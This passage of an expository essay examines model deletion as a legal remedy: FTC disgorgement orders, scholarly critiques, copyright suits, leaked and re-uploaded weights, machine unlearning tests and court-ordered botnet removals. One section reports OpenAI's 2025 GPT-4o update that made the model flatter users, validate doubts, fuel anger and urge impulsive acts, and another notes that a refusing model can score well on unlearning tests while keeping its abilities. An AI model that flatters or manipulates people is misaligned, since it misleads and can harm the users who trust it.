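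The order probably had little effect. According to the Benton Institute, Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, so there may have been nobody left to carry out the order. The settlements with two individuals were likely more useful. In a July 2019 release, the FTC announced that Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, would have to delete the data and any related work product.

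Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, switched on face recognition by default, and until April 2019 most users could not switch it off. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about their control over this feature and had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. Everalbum used customers' photos to develop its own face recognition technology, which it also supplied to businesses. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the settlement made the company forfeit "the fruits of its deception".

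The link between data and models was weaker in the FTC's case against WW (formerly Weight Watchers), whose Kurbo app tracked the weight of children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the company had collected the children's data without proper notice or parental consent and kept them too long. Lee (2025) points out in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the FTC demanded the deletion of models without alleging that WW had trained any on those data. WW may therefore have had no such models to delete.

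In 2023 the FTC reached similar settlements with Edmodo, an education platform, and Ring, which makes home security cameras. Ring had to delete models developed from customers' old recordings "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". That exception gives a company a reason to argue that its models are too entangled to delete.

The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was the first in which the FTC alleged that a company had used an AI system unfairly. Rite Aid bought face recognition systems from two vendors to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the company did not test their accuracy beforehand or train its staff properly. The system matched a Black woman with an image of someone described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and staff searched an 11-year-old girl after another false match. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the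 largest group, but most of the stores that used face recognition were in other areas.

| Company and date of final order | Models to delete | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | "any algorithms or equations" that came wholly or partly from the Facebook data | Sworn list of recipients |
| Everalbum, May 2021 | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" users' biometric data | Deletion of face data from users who had not consented |
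| WW, March 2022 | Models developed wholly or partly using children's data from Kurbo | Penalty of $1.5 million; no use of the old data without parental consent |
| Rite Aid, February 2024 | Models derived wholly or partly from the photos and videos of customers | Five-year ban on face recognition; instructions to third parties to delete |

Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, wrote in 2022 that the FTC had given companies 90 days or less to destroy their models. The Rite Aid order also required the company to tell anyone who had received the images to delete them and any models built from them. These recipients had not agreed to the settlement, and Lee notes that it is unclear what would happen if one refused.

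### Later orders and doubts at the FTC

Lee and Wilf-Townsend list five more orders from April 2024 to January 2025, citing each one directly. X-Mode Social, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla dealt in location data, and Cerebral provided mental health care online. Avast, which had sold customers' browsing data after claiming that its software would block tracking, also had to pay $16.5 million.

The FTC did not always demand deletion when it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices and using them to train voice recognition models. Amazon kept the models and agreed not to train on such recordings in future.

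The FTC may now be moving away from ordering companies to delete models. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported a conference remark by Commissioner Mark Meador on 30 March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The remark does not establish a policy, but it may lead companies to think they are less likely to lose a model, which would weaken the threat of deletion even if the FTC never announces a change.

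The FTC has few alternatives in an ordinary deception case. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the law the FTC had used for decades to recover money for consumers did not allow this. The FTC again asked Congress to restore the power in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Wilf-Townsend argues that the ruling does not affect model deletion, because deletion is forward-looking and involves no money. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed his and Lee's articles for Jotwell in 2025, suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement for the tools they were losing. This could explain why the orders became more frequent, but not how they began, since the FTC had used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica and announced the Everalbum settlement before the ruling.

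The FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception, though it can for some other laws, such as the children's privacy law it used against WW. If the FTC stops ordering model deletion, a company that deceives adults about their data for the first time may face little more than an order not to do it again, unless it agrees to pay in a settlement, as Avast did.

### Unlawful data and harmful use

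Lee argues that regulators and litigants have been using one name for two remedies. A regulator may order deletion because a company took the training data unlawfully, even if the model is harmless, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. It may instead order deletion because the model's use is harming people, even if the training was lawful. The second remedy is closer to a product recall and requires evidence about what the model does rather than where its data came from.

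The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had wrongly used face recognition, but its order required the deletion of models trained on images that Rite Aid had collected while using it. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The ban did not apply to the vendors, which could go on supplying the same software to other shops unless they had trained their systems on those images.

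Amazon's experimental tool for screening job applications is a better candidate for deletion on the grounds of harmful use. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Engineers removed the effect of particular terms but could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon scrapped it without being ordered to. Screening applicants was the tool's only real purpose, so a ban on that use would have made it useless.

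### Lee's objections

Deletion often does not fit the harm. Lee argues that in the Rite Aid case the data were a by-product of the wrong. Even with an accurate and unbiased system, the company could have watched customers more closely in some neighbourhoods than in others, and its staff could have overreacted to matches. This is a good objection to deleting the models, but a weaker one to deleting the photos. Some entries in Rite Aid's database had produced many false matches, and deleting them prevented them from producing more if the company resumed face recognition after five years.

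An order to delete models also takes nothing from a company that has none. Rite Aid did not develop models, so Lee thinks this part of the order did little to deter it. If a supplier breaks the law and lies about it to a developer, the developer can lose a model while the supplier loses nothing. This objection does not apply to Everalbum, which built its own technology from its customers' photos. Even a deceived developer could have asked more questions, and the risk of losing a model is a reason to ask them. Gesser and colleagues advised companies to record which data went into each important model, investigate their vendors and plan for a model's sudden loss. Companies may have ignored this advice, but it suggests that the orders attracted attention beyond the parties involved.

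A regulator can also impose different sanctions on different companies in the same case. Lee describes a South Korean case from January 2025 in which the data protection authority fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay for passing on the data of about 40 million people without proper consent. It ordered Alipay, which had received the data, to destroy the model it had built to predict which users would run short of funds.

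Another objection is that deletion can take more from a company than it gained. If the company would have trained almost the same model without the unlawful data, its gain was only the difference between the two models. Lee compares this to a rule in US criminal procedure that lets prosecutors use unlawfully obtained evidence if the police would have found it anyway. The comparison is fair, but a company can easily claim afterwards that it would have managed without the data. It may also have reached the market months earlier because it did not look for lawful data. A court could test the company's claim by ordering it to retrain without the unlawful data by a set date.

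The volume of the data is a poor guide to their value. Thomson Reuters based its legal assistant, CoCounsel, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and trained it further on more than 30,000 legal questions. These were tiny in volume compared with GPT-4's training data, but they probably account for much of what lawyers pay for. Lee accepts that deleting the specialised model might be right if a company had obtained such questions unlawfully.

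When many businesses rely on the same model, the hardest objection to deleting it is the damage to third parties. A language model might discriminate against women when one company uses it to screen résumés but cause no trouble when another uses it to summarise emails. Deleting it would disable both products. Finding out who depends on a component can also be difficult. Engineers sometimes switch one off briefly to see who complains, which they call a "scream test". The objection matters less for the FTC's early cases, which Wilf-Townsend thinks probably involved specialised tools.

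A regulator could give customers time to switch, or forbid the harmful use and leave the model intact. Lee often prefers to forbid the use. If hiring software rejects older applicants, for example, a court can prohibit the employer from rejecting people because of their age and require it to offer interviews to those it turned away. Such an order would also cover discrimination by human recruiters.

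### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful training data is enough to require the model's deletion. Taken literally, the rule would let someone who wrote a 500-word blog post threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand far more than the post was worth. He trusts the FTC to use some restraint but expects less from private plaintiffs, who benefit from a large settlement whatever its effect on the public.

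He would have a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would probably be appropriate. Otherwise, the judge would consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law and whether keeping the model would do more harm than deleting it, including to outsiders. The judge would also look for a narrower remedy, such as a filter on the model's outputs, further training, or a fee for each infringing output.

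US courts already handle a similar problem with buildings. When someone builds over a boundary, courts usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know, though they may make the owner buy the strip of land. They are much less sympathetic to a builder who knew. In her Jotwell review, Kaminski objects that applying this test to models could bring back the valuation problems that deletion avoids. This is a serious difficulty for cases in the middle, but at the extremes a judge needs only a very rough estimate.

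Wilf-Townsend gives figures for one such extreme. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that total. He puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a company spent $200 million training a model on 13 trillion tokens, and a collection as long as Shakespeare's works turned out to be unlawful. If every token contributed equally, the collection's share of the training cost would be about $18. The table compares three possible responses, with the fine set at the amount WW paid.

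| Response | Cost to the company | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1.5 million | The data and the model |
| Deletion of the unlawful data | Almost nothing | The model |
| Deletion of the data and the model | $200 million, plus revenue lost during retraining | Its lawful data |

Deleting the model would cost the company about 11 million times the collection's share. But that share, $18, understates what the company gained by breaking the law. A company that takes one collection without checking has probably skipped the checks on many others, and its real gain is the money it saved by skipping them. Suppose it saved $5 million and has a 10% chance of being sanctioned. The sanction must then exceed $50 million to meet the deterrence condition. Only deletion would deter the company, because its expected cost is at least $20 million, compared with $150,000 for the fine in the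 table.

A fine of $60 million would also deter the company, without destroying anything useful. The case for deletion is therefore much stronger when the regulator cannot impose a fine that large. Deletion is also a poorly matched penalty, because its size depends on the cost of the model rather than the seriousness of the wrong. A smaller company that skipped the same checks and spent $20 million on training would face an expected loss of about $2 million, less than the $5 million it saved.

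### Whether keeping the model makes infringement pay

Companies usually take data to use them, so if a regulator removes the data and leaves the model, the company may keep most of what it wanted. Wilf-Townsend accepts this argument despite his worries about proportion. He adds that an existing model can help a company train its next one, and that a fine for past conduct does not stop the company from still earning money from the model. In 2019, when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube, Chopra similarly objected that the penalty did not reverse the increase in the value of YouTube's algorithm.

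Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that a company cannot make an unlawfully trained model lawful by repairing it later. Even if a perfect repair made the model's outputs match those of a model that never saw the data, they argue, the company would still be liable because it infringed copyright when it copied the works. Similarly, a thief who returns stolen property may get a lighter punishment but has still committed theft. Because the value of the works can persist in the weights, they conclude that courts may have to strip the company of its gains and, in some cases, act against the model itself.

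Their argument is stronger on liability than on deletion. If the wrong was complete once the company copied the works, a court can deal with it through damages or a surrender of profits, which plaintiffs are also seeking from OpenAI over its agents. Deletion needs the further claim that the model is itself an unlawful copy or will go on causing harm. Utsunomiya and colleagues make that claim for works that someone could extract from the weights, even if a filter normally hides them. Such extraction does happen: Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data word for word from ChatGPT. For works that nobody can recover, the case for payment is better than the case for deletion. (Whether deletion can be technically complete is a separate question.)

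They also assume that training on copyrighted works without permission is infringement. US courts have not settled this, and two California judges found fair use in cases against AI companies in June 2025.

### Deletion in copyright disputes

US copyright law allows, but does not require, a court to order the destruction of articles that can be used to make unlawful copies. The New York Times invoked this provision in asking a court to destroy OpenAI's GPT models and any other language models that incorporated its articles. Wilf-Townsend cites a count from early 2024 in which four of 16 copyright complaints against developers of generative AI explicitly asked for models to be destroyed. To win such an order, a plaintiff would have to show an injury that money cannot repair, and the court would weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

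Anthropic's settlement with authors was narrower. According to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, based at an Indian law school, the destruction remedy in the case applied to stored datasets and not to the models' parameters. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies infringed copyright. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to a November 2026 report in The Rio Times.

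The remedy fits Alsup's ruling, because the wrong lay in obtaining and keeping the pirated books. Destroying the files stopped Anthropic from using them again but did not remove whatever the models had already learned from them. Anthropic kept the models, but it paid 1,000 times WW's penalty and more than seven times the training cost in the example above. The authors could demand so much because copyright law allows damages for each work. People whose photos or browsing history a company has misused seldom have a claim worth as much, because US courts are reluctant to put a dollar value on a loss of privacy.

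## Whether deletion reaches every copy of a model

Whether a deletion order reaches every copy of a model depends on who else has the weights. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of a hosted model from all its users within days. But weights that leaked from other companies, or that those companies published and then withdrew, have stayed in circulation.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

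In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and accidentally made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

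OpenAI's withdrawal of the faulty version reached every user because no user had the weights. But OpenAI could keep a copy on its own computers and did not report destroying it, so the withdrawal was not a deletion. A retained copy hardly matters when the fault is in how a chatbot talks to people, as long as nobody puts it back into service. It would matter more if the company had trained the model on unlawful data, or if someone might steal the weights.

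OpenAI withdrew the update without an order from a regulator and promised to treat similar faults as reasons to block a launch. Some of its expert testers had felt the update was slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. A provider that can reverse a release in days may be more willing to take such a risk.

### Leaked and withdrawn weights

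In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan the following month and spread quickly. People could soon get the model through torrents, which let downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single host can take it down.

On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a project that helped people download LLaMA's weights. GitHub removed the project and all its linked copies, 403 repositories in total, which contained a download tool rather than the weights themselves. This made LLaMA a little harder to get but did not affect the torrents or the files people had already downloaded.

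Even a short release can be irreversible. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI took days to react, but its withdrawal was complete, unlike Microsoft's.

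### Image models of real people

Civitai is a site where people share models that generate images. Most are adapters, small files that adjust a larger model, for example so that it can depict a particular person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that about 15% of the site's adapters imitated specific individuals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 deepfake models, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times.

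In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It deleted at least 50,000 models, but it had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate archive site identified each file for visitors. The reporter traced the files with a list from Wagner and Cetinic that included each model's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents.

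Roughly a tenth of the deleted models were still public on one other site, and nobody can count the private copies. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that some of the models stayed up on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

A later count in *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers more sites, eight in total. It found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that the main sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. The archive site listed 8,318 of these, and 997 of those (12%) were still available there after Civitai had removed them. These figures are minimums, because the researchers searched by keyword and would have missed models with innocuous descriptions.

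Stricter rules may prompt people to make copies. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. Of the harmful models that Wang and colleagues date to that month on the archive site, 79% were added on 24 April. A site planning a mass deletion would do better to remove the files first and explain afterwards, though uploaders with a legitimate reason to keep a model would then lose the chance to object.

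It is unclear how much harm the removals prevented. A model that can be found only through an archive is harder to get, and some would-be users will give up. But *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that activity moved elsewhere after a similar disruption in spring 2025, when the US made it a federal crime to share such images and a major deepfake site closed. The study compared deepfake sections of other forums with sections for other kinds of pornography, and found that both requests for deepfakes and sharing of them increased. It measured images rather than models, and could not separate the effect of the law from that of the closure.

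Removing models of named people also does not stop tools that can work from a single photograph. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. Civitai probably never had models of most of these people to delete.

### What a complete deletion has to cover

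An order that names only the finished model could leave much of it in existence. A complete deletion has to cover:

- Training checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training in case something goes wrong. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model.
- Backups, including those that a cloud company makes automatically.
- Fine-tuned versions, which someone has adapted through further training. Nearly all the harmful image models whose origin Wang and colleagues could identify were of this kind. A full fine-tuned model contains most of what the original learned, whereas an adapter is useless without the larger model it adjusts.
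- Models trained on the deleted model's outputs. These may have acquired some of its abilities without containing any of its files, so a search for copied files would miss them.
- Customers' copies, including those on the servers of companies that sell access to models. Wang and colleagues found two such companies offering 3,930 of the models between them.

The FTC's orders cover models built partly from unlawful data, but a company could argue that they don't cover a model trained only on another model's outputs. Deleting such a model would also be harsh on a developer who bought the outputs in good faith.

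### Verifying that a model is gone

An inspector can watch an engineer erase a file and check that it is gone from the disk, but cannot establish that no other copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy may be on a disconnected disk. Searching more disks may reveal a remaining copy, but it cannot prove that deletion was complete.

Auditors can reduce uncertainty about whether copies remain by searching a company's storage for files with the same hash as the deleted model, reading transfer logs and backup schedules, and interviewing the engineers who had access. They also need to compare the weights directly, since changing a single number gives the file a different hash.

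A company's own records are weaker evidence. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that stores hashes of models and training data so that auditors can detect later changes. The system does not protect against an operator who can replace both a file and its recorded hash. A regulator could deal with this by recording the hashes itself before it orders the deletion, or by having an outside party hold them.

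A sworn statement makes lying riskier, though it adds no technical proof. A company that hides a copy risks prosecution for the false statement as well as a penalty for breaking the order, and the executive who signs may be personally liable. Any engineer who knows about the copy can also expose the lie. The statement is most useful when it has to list everyone who received the model, because the regulator can then question those recipients. An audit and a sworn statement together may be convincing for a hosted model that only a few people could copy, but they offer little assurance about a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

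### Exact unlearning

Unlearning is a milder alternative to deletion. The company keeps the model but alters it so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the word for methods that aim to match a model retrained from scratch without those data. In exact unlearning, the altered model is statistically identical to the retrained one. (The comparison has to be statistical because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights.)

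The simplest exact way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the whole model without it, but this is very expensive for the largest models. A 2021 method called SISA reduces the cost by dividing the training data into shards, training a separate small model on each, and combining the models' answers, for example by a vote. Each record influences only one of the small models, so only that one needs retraining when the record must be deleted.

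Suppose a company divides a million records into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each. To remove one record, it retrains one of the 20 models, or about 5% of the system. The saving shrinks quickly if the unwanted records are scattered across shards. With k records spread at random, the company retrains an average share of 1 − 0.95^k of the system.

| Records to remove | Average share of the system to retrain |
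|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Sharding therefore suits occasional requests from individuals better than a judgment in favour of thousands of authors. A company could reduce the retraining needed to remove a supplier's data by keeping each supplier's data in one shard. But it must choose the shards before training, and 20 small models each trained on a twentieth of the data may perform worse than one large model trained on all of it. *Unlearning at Scale* describes another exact method, which records a training run in enough detail to replay it without the deleted text.

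### Approximate unlearning and its tests

Most methods for large language models are approximate. They adjust the finished weights, for example by training the model to give a lower probability to the text it is supposed to forget. In the definition that Yoon and colleagues use, the result only has to come close enough to the retrained model:

distance(altered model, retrained model) ≤ τ,

where τ is the largest difference that the tester will accept. The tester can measure the distance between the weights or between the models' answers. An auditor would ideally compare against a retrained model, but the company chose unlearning to avoid paying for one.

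Many tests therefore measure something easier. Yoon and colleagues compare several of the main ones:

- TOFU checks whether the altered model assigns probabilities to right and wrong answers in the same way as a retrained one. Some later studies use TOFU without the retrained model.
- MUSE also has a retrained model for comparison. It uses this to test whether an outsider can tell that particular records were in the training data, but its tests for memorised text and facts mainly reward low scores.
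- WMDP asks questions about dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security, and counts a lower score as success. It measures whether a developer has suppressed an ability, not whether the influence of particular data is gone.

A model that refuses to answer can do well on a test that rewards low scores, but it may still keep abilities it gained from the deleted data. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the model can no longer reproduce those solutions but still solves similar problems, the company may have kept the benefit it wanted from the data. Their definition would allow this only if a model retrained without the solutions could also solve similar problems.

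Removing material from a model often does not last. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested six common removal methods on two open-weight language models, using academic abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems as the material to remove. After a single removal request, the models did worse on that material and only slightly worse on the rest, but brief further training often restored most of the lost performance. Repeated requests sometimes did permanent damage, including to a model's performance on material it was supposed to keep. The methods rarely achieved lasting removal without such damage.

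These results don't prove that the material was always still in the weights. Recovery was fastest when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material, but a model that had never seen that material would also learn something from it. Training on other text also brought some of the material back, though more slowly, which is stronger evidence that it had remained in the weights. Kamachee and colleagues cite newer methods for image models that withstand further training for longer, but *Unlearning in LLMs*, a January 2026 survey, concludes that most methods still involve trade-offs between practicality, completeness and robustness.

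The tests can mislead in other ways. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) warns that general damage to a model can hide the traces of a record even if the model has not selectively forgotten it, so an auditor should also check performance on the retained data. But *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 published models, found that a harmless recalibration could change a model's measured performance on retained data while its accuracy on the removed data stayed the same. A company could therefore pass or fail because of a technical setting unrelated to deletion.

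A regulator can run better tests than an ordinary user because it may be able to obtain the versions of the model from before and after unlearning. It would then have to keep the old version secure, since it still contains what the company had to remove. Comparing the two versions can also reveal which records the company deleted, so publishing both could expose the people who asked for privacy.

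Unlearning makes the most sense for hosted models, where the provider controls further training and can add filters. With an open-weight model, anyone who wants the removed material back can train the new version further or use an old copy.

### Remedies after the weights are public

Police have sometimes removed malicious software from other people's computers under court orders, but no remote command can delete a model file on a disconnected disk. The remaining options are to make public copies harder to get, regulate what people do with them, and hold the releaser responsible.

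Hosting sites are the most practical place to start, because much of the copying depends on a few people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files on Hugging Face to only 424 accounts. They propose that sites share the hashes of models they remove, so that a file banned on one site is easy to recognise on the others. This would catch only exact copies, and it requires sites to agree on what to ban. 404 Media found that Hugging Face's policy did not explicitly prohibit models of real people, although Kamachee and colleagues argue that the re-uploaded models broke its rules on sexual content.

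Duties on users can come from a licence or from the law. Kamachee and colleagues call licence terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. A criminal law also binds people who never accepted a licence, but private use is just as hard to detect, so p in the deterrence condition is very small. Duties work better on businesses that sell access to a model, because a regulator can identify them and order them to stop.

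Holding releasers liable is meant to make developers take more care before a release; it cannot recall the weights afterwards. Developers could, for example, remove sexual images from the training data, and Kamachee and colleagues offer some evidence that this helps. Stability AI filtered out adult content before training version 2 of its image model Stable Diffusion, and appears to have relaxed the filter for its successor, SDXL, after users complained.

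| Version | Sexually explicit variants on Civitai | Explicit variants per ordinary variant |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 overstates the direct effect of filtering, because people made far fewer variants of version 2 overall. The ratio, which fell by more than half, is a fairer measure. The filter may also have contributed to the version's unpopularity, which would explain why a company is reluctant to filter unless it expects to pay for the harm.

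Older, unfiltered models will remain available whatever the next developer does, but liability could still affect which tools people use in a few years, because users move on to better models. Wan, an open-weight video model from Alibaba, produced about two-thirds of the videos that Cui and colleagues examined, and its first version dates only from 2025. Liability can have this effect only if the releaser is a company with money to lose and not an anonymous account.

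## Court-ordered removal of botnets

A botnet is a network of computers infected with software that lets an outsider control them, for example to steal passwords, spread other malicious software or flood websites with traffic. Removing botnets is the closest precedent for stopping harmful software on machines that innocent people own. Since 2011, US courts have let the FBI send infected computers commands that stop or delete the software, even though the owners are not parties to the case and many don't know about the infection. This works because the software regularly contacts a server for instructions, which a downloaded copy of an AI model does not do.

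### Remedies in computer misuse law

US federal law makes it a crime to send a program or command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment of a system's integrity, so installing malicious software can count as damage even if it destroys nothing. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, describes the sentencing of three men who wrote and used Mirai, the software behind some of the largest botnet attacks of 2016. They avoided prison by helping investigators, but the court ordered restitution of $127,000, and one of them later had to pay another $8.6 million for attacks on a university. Victims can also sue, and plaintiffs have brought computer misuse claims against OpenAI over its agents.

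Botnet operators are often anonymous or abroad, which makes them hard to prosecute. An injunction can instead target the businesses that a botnet depends on. In June 2009 a court ordered the internet providers and data centres serving a company called 3FN to disconnect it. The FTC (2010) alleged that 3FN hosted servers controlling more than 4,500 malicious programs.

Police can also seize the servers that issue a botnet's orders and the domain names that infected computers use to find those servers. If police redirect a domain name to their own server, the operator loses contact with the computers, but the malicious software stays on them.

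US police can use a special kind of search warrant to remove a botnet. A federal magistrate judge's warrants normally cover only the judge's own district. But Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers and the affected machines are in at least five districts. According to NetSec.News' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers*, the rule changed in 2016 partly to help clean up botnets.

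### Coreflood

Coreflood infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade and recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. In April 2011 the US government sued 13 unknown "John Doe" defendants. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* explains that agents seized five control servers and 29 domain names, and that a court issued a temporary restraining order. This short-term injunction let the government set up substitute servers. When an infected computer in the US contacted these servers for instructions, they sent back a command to stop running Coreflood.

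The command paused Coreflood but did not remove it, and the software tried to run again whenever the computer restarted. During the pause, the operators could not update Coreflood to evade antivirus programs, so security companies could update those programs to detect it. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without data leaking in the meantime.

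The government gave internet providers the addresses of infected customers and a notice to pass on. The FBI directly contacted victims it could identify, including three airports and five banks or financial institutions. Owners could opt out of the stop command, but the FBI needed their written consent to uninstall Coreflood. By June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of some two dozen victims, none of whom reported problems, according to Krebs on Security (2011).

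The US *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that in about ten days, contacts from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the US and by more than 75% abroad, where the FBI sent no stop commands. The seizures, which cut off updates everywhere, may therefore account for most of the decline. The larger US decline could be due to the stop commands or to faster notification of American owners. The figures count contacts rather than computers, and the last day counted was Good Friday, when many office machines were probably off.

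The FBI then planned to shut down its substitute server. Coreflood would start running again on computers that were still infected, but its operators could not reach them without the seized domain names. The operation thus incapacitated the operators more fully than the software. Coreflood's age also helped. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets check whether a command comes from their operator.

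### Emotet's return

Emotet, which criminals used mainly to deliver other malicious software, came back within ten months of an unusually thorough takedown. In January 2021, police from several countries took over its servers. They sent infected machines a replacement file that cut the machines off from Emotet's operators and later uninstalled the malware. In February, an FBI agent asked a federal court in North Carolina for a Rule 41 warrant to search infected computers (Newman, 2021, *Affidavit in Support of an Application*).

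In November 2021 another botnet, TrickBot, began installing new copies of Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected. The police had dealt with the old infections, but removing every copy from the infected computers would not have prevented the new ones, because someone still had Emotet's code and a partner able to distribute it.

### Web shells on Exchange servers

In early 2021, hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hacking may have affected 60,000 or more Microsoft customers worldwide. Many owners removed the web shells after public warnings, but hundreds belonging to one early group remained at the end of March.

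The US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the FBI's application to a judge in Texas for 14 days of remote access to infected servers under Rule 41. The FBI thought most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the web shells themselves, because the files had unusual names or the owners lacked the skill. Agents would enter each web shell, copy it as evidence and send the server a command to delete it. They had already tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on the code.

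The operation did not fix the flaws in Exchange or search for anything else the hackers had installed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange*. Owners who had not updated the software could be hacked again. The FBI also said its removal covered as many systems as it could manage, but did not claim to have reached them all.

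Owners learned of the operation only afterwards. The FBI had asked to delay notice for up to 30 days so the hackers would not hear about it and change their web shells. It announced the removal on 13 April, four days after the 14-day period began. It then emailed owners from an official address or asked their internet providers to tell them.

### PlugX

PlugX is malicious software that lets hackers take files from a computer. A group that the US says was paid by the Chinese government developed one version, which spreads through USB drives. In 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address of a server that this version contacted. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, report that 2.5 million different internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacted the server over six months. They warn that someone can reuse a botnet that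 seems dead, so the infections were dangerous even if the original hackers had lost interest.

Working with French police, the FBI obtained nine successive warrants from a court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024, to delete the PlugX malware from US computers. When an infected computer contacted PlugX's command server, the server replied with a command that made the malware delete its files and itself. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks by 3 January 2025, when the last warrant expired.

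It is hard to say what share of the infected computers this was. The FBI's December 2024 *Affidavit in Support of an Application* states that at least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. But a computer's IP address can change, so that number may represent far fewer machines. The affidavit also states that numerous US computers were still infected and that the rate of removal had been steady, so the work was probably unfinished when it stopped a few weeks later.

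The command also did not clean infected USB drives, which could then reinfect a cleaned computer. Sekoia's researchers had proposed a second method that would clean connected drives too, but the international campaign mainly used the simpler command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses in ten countries, or nearly 11 per address. Many computers may share an address, but some of the repeated commands may also have been sent to reinfected computers.

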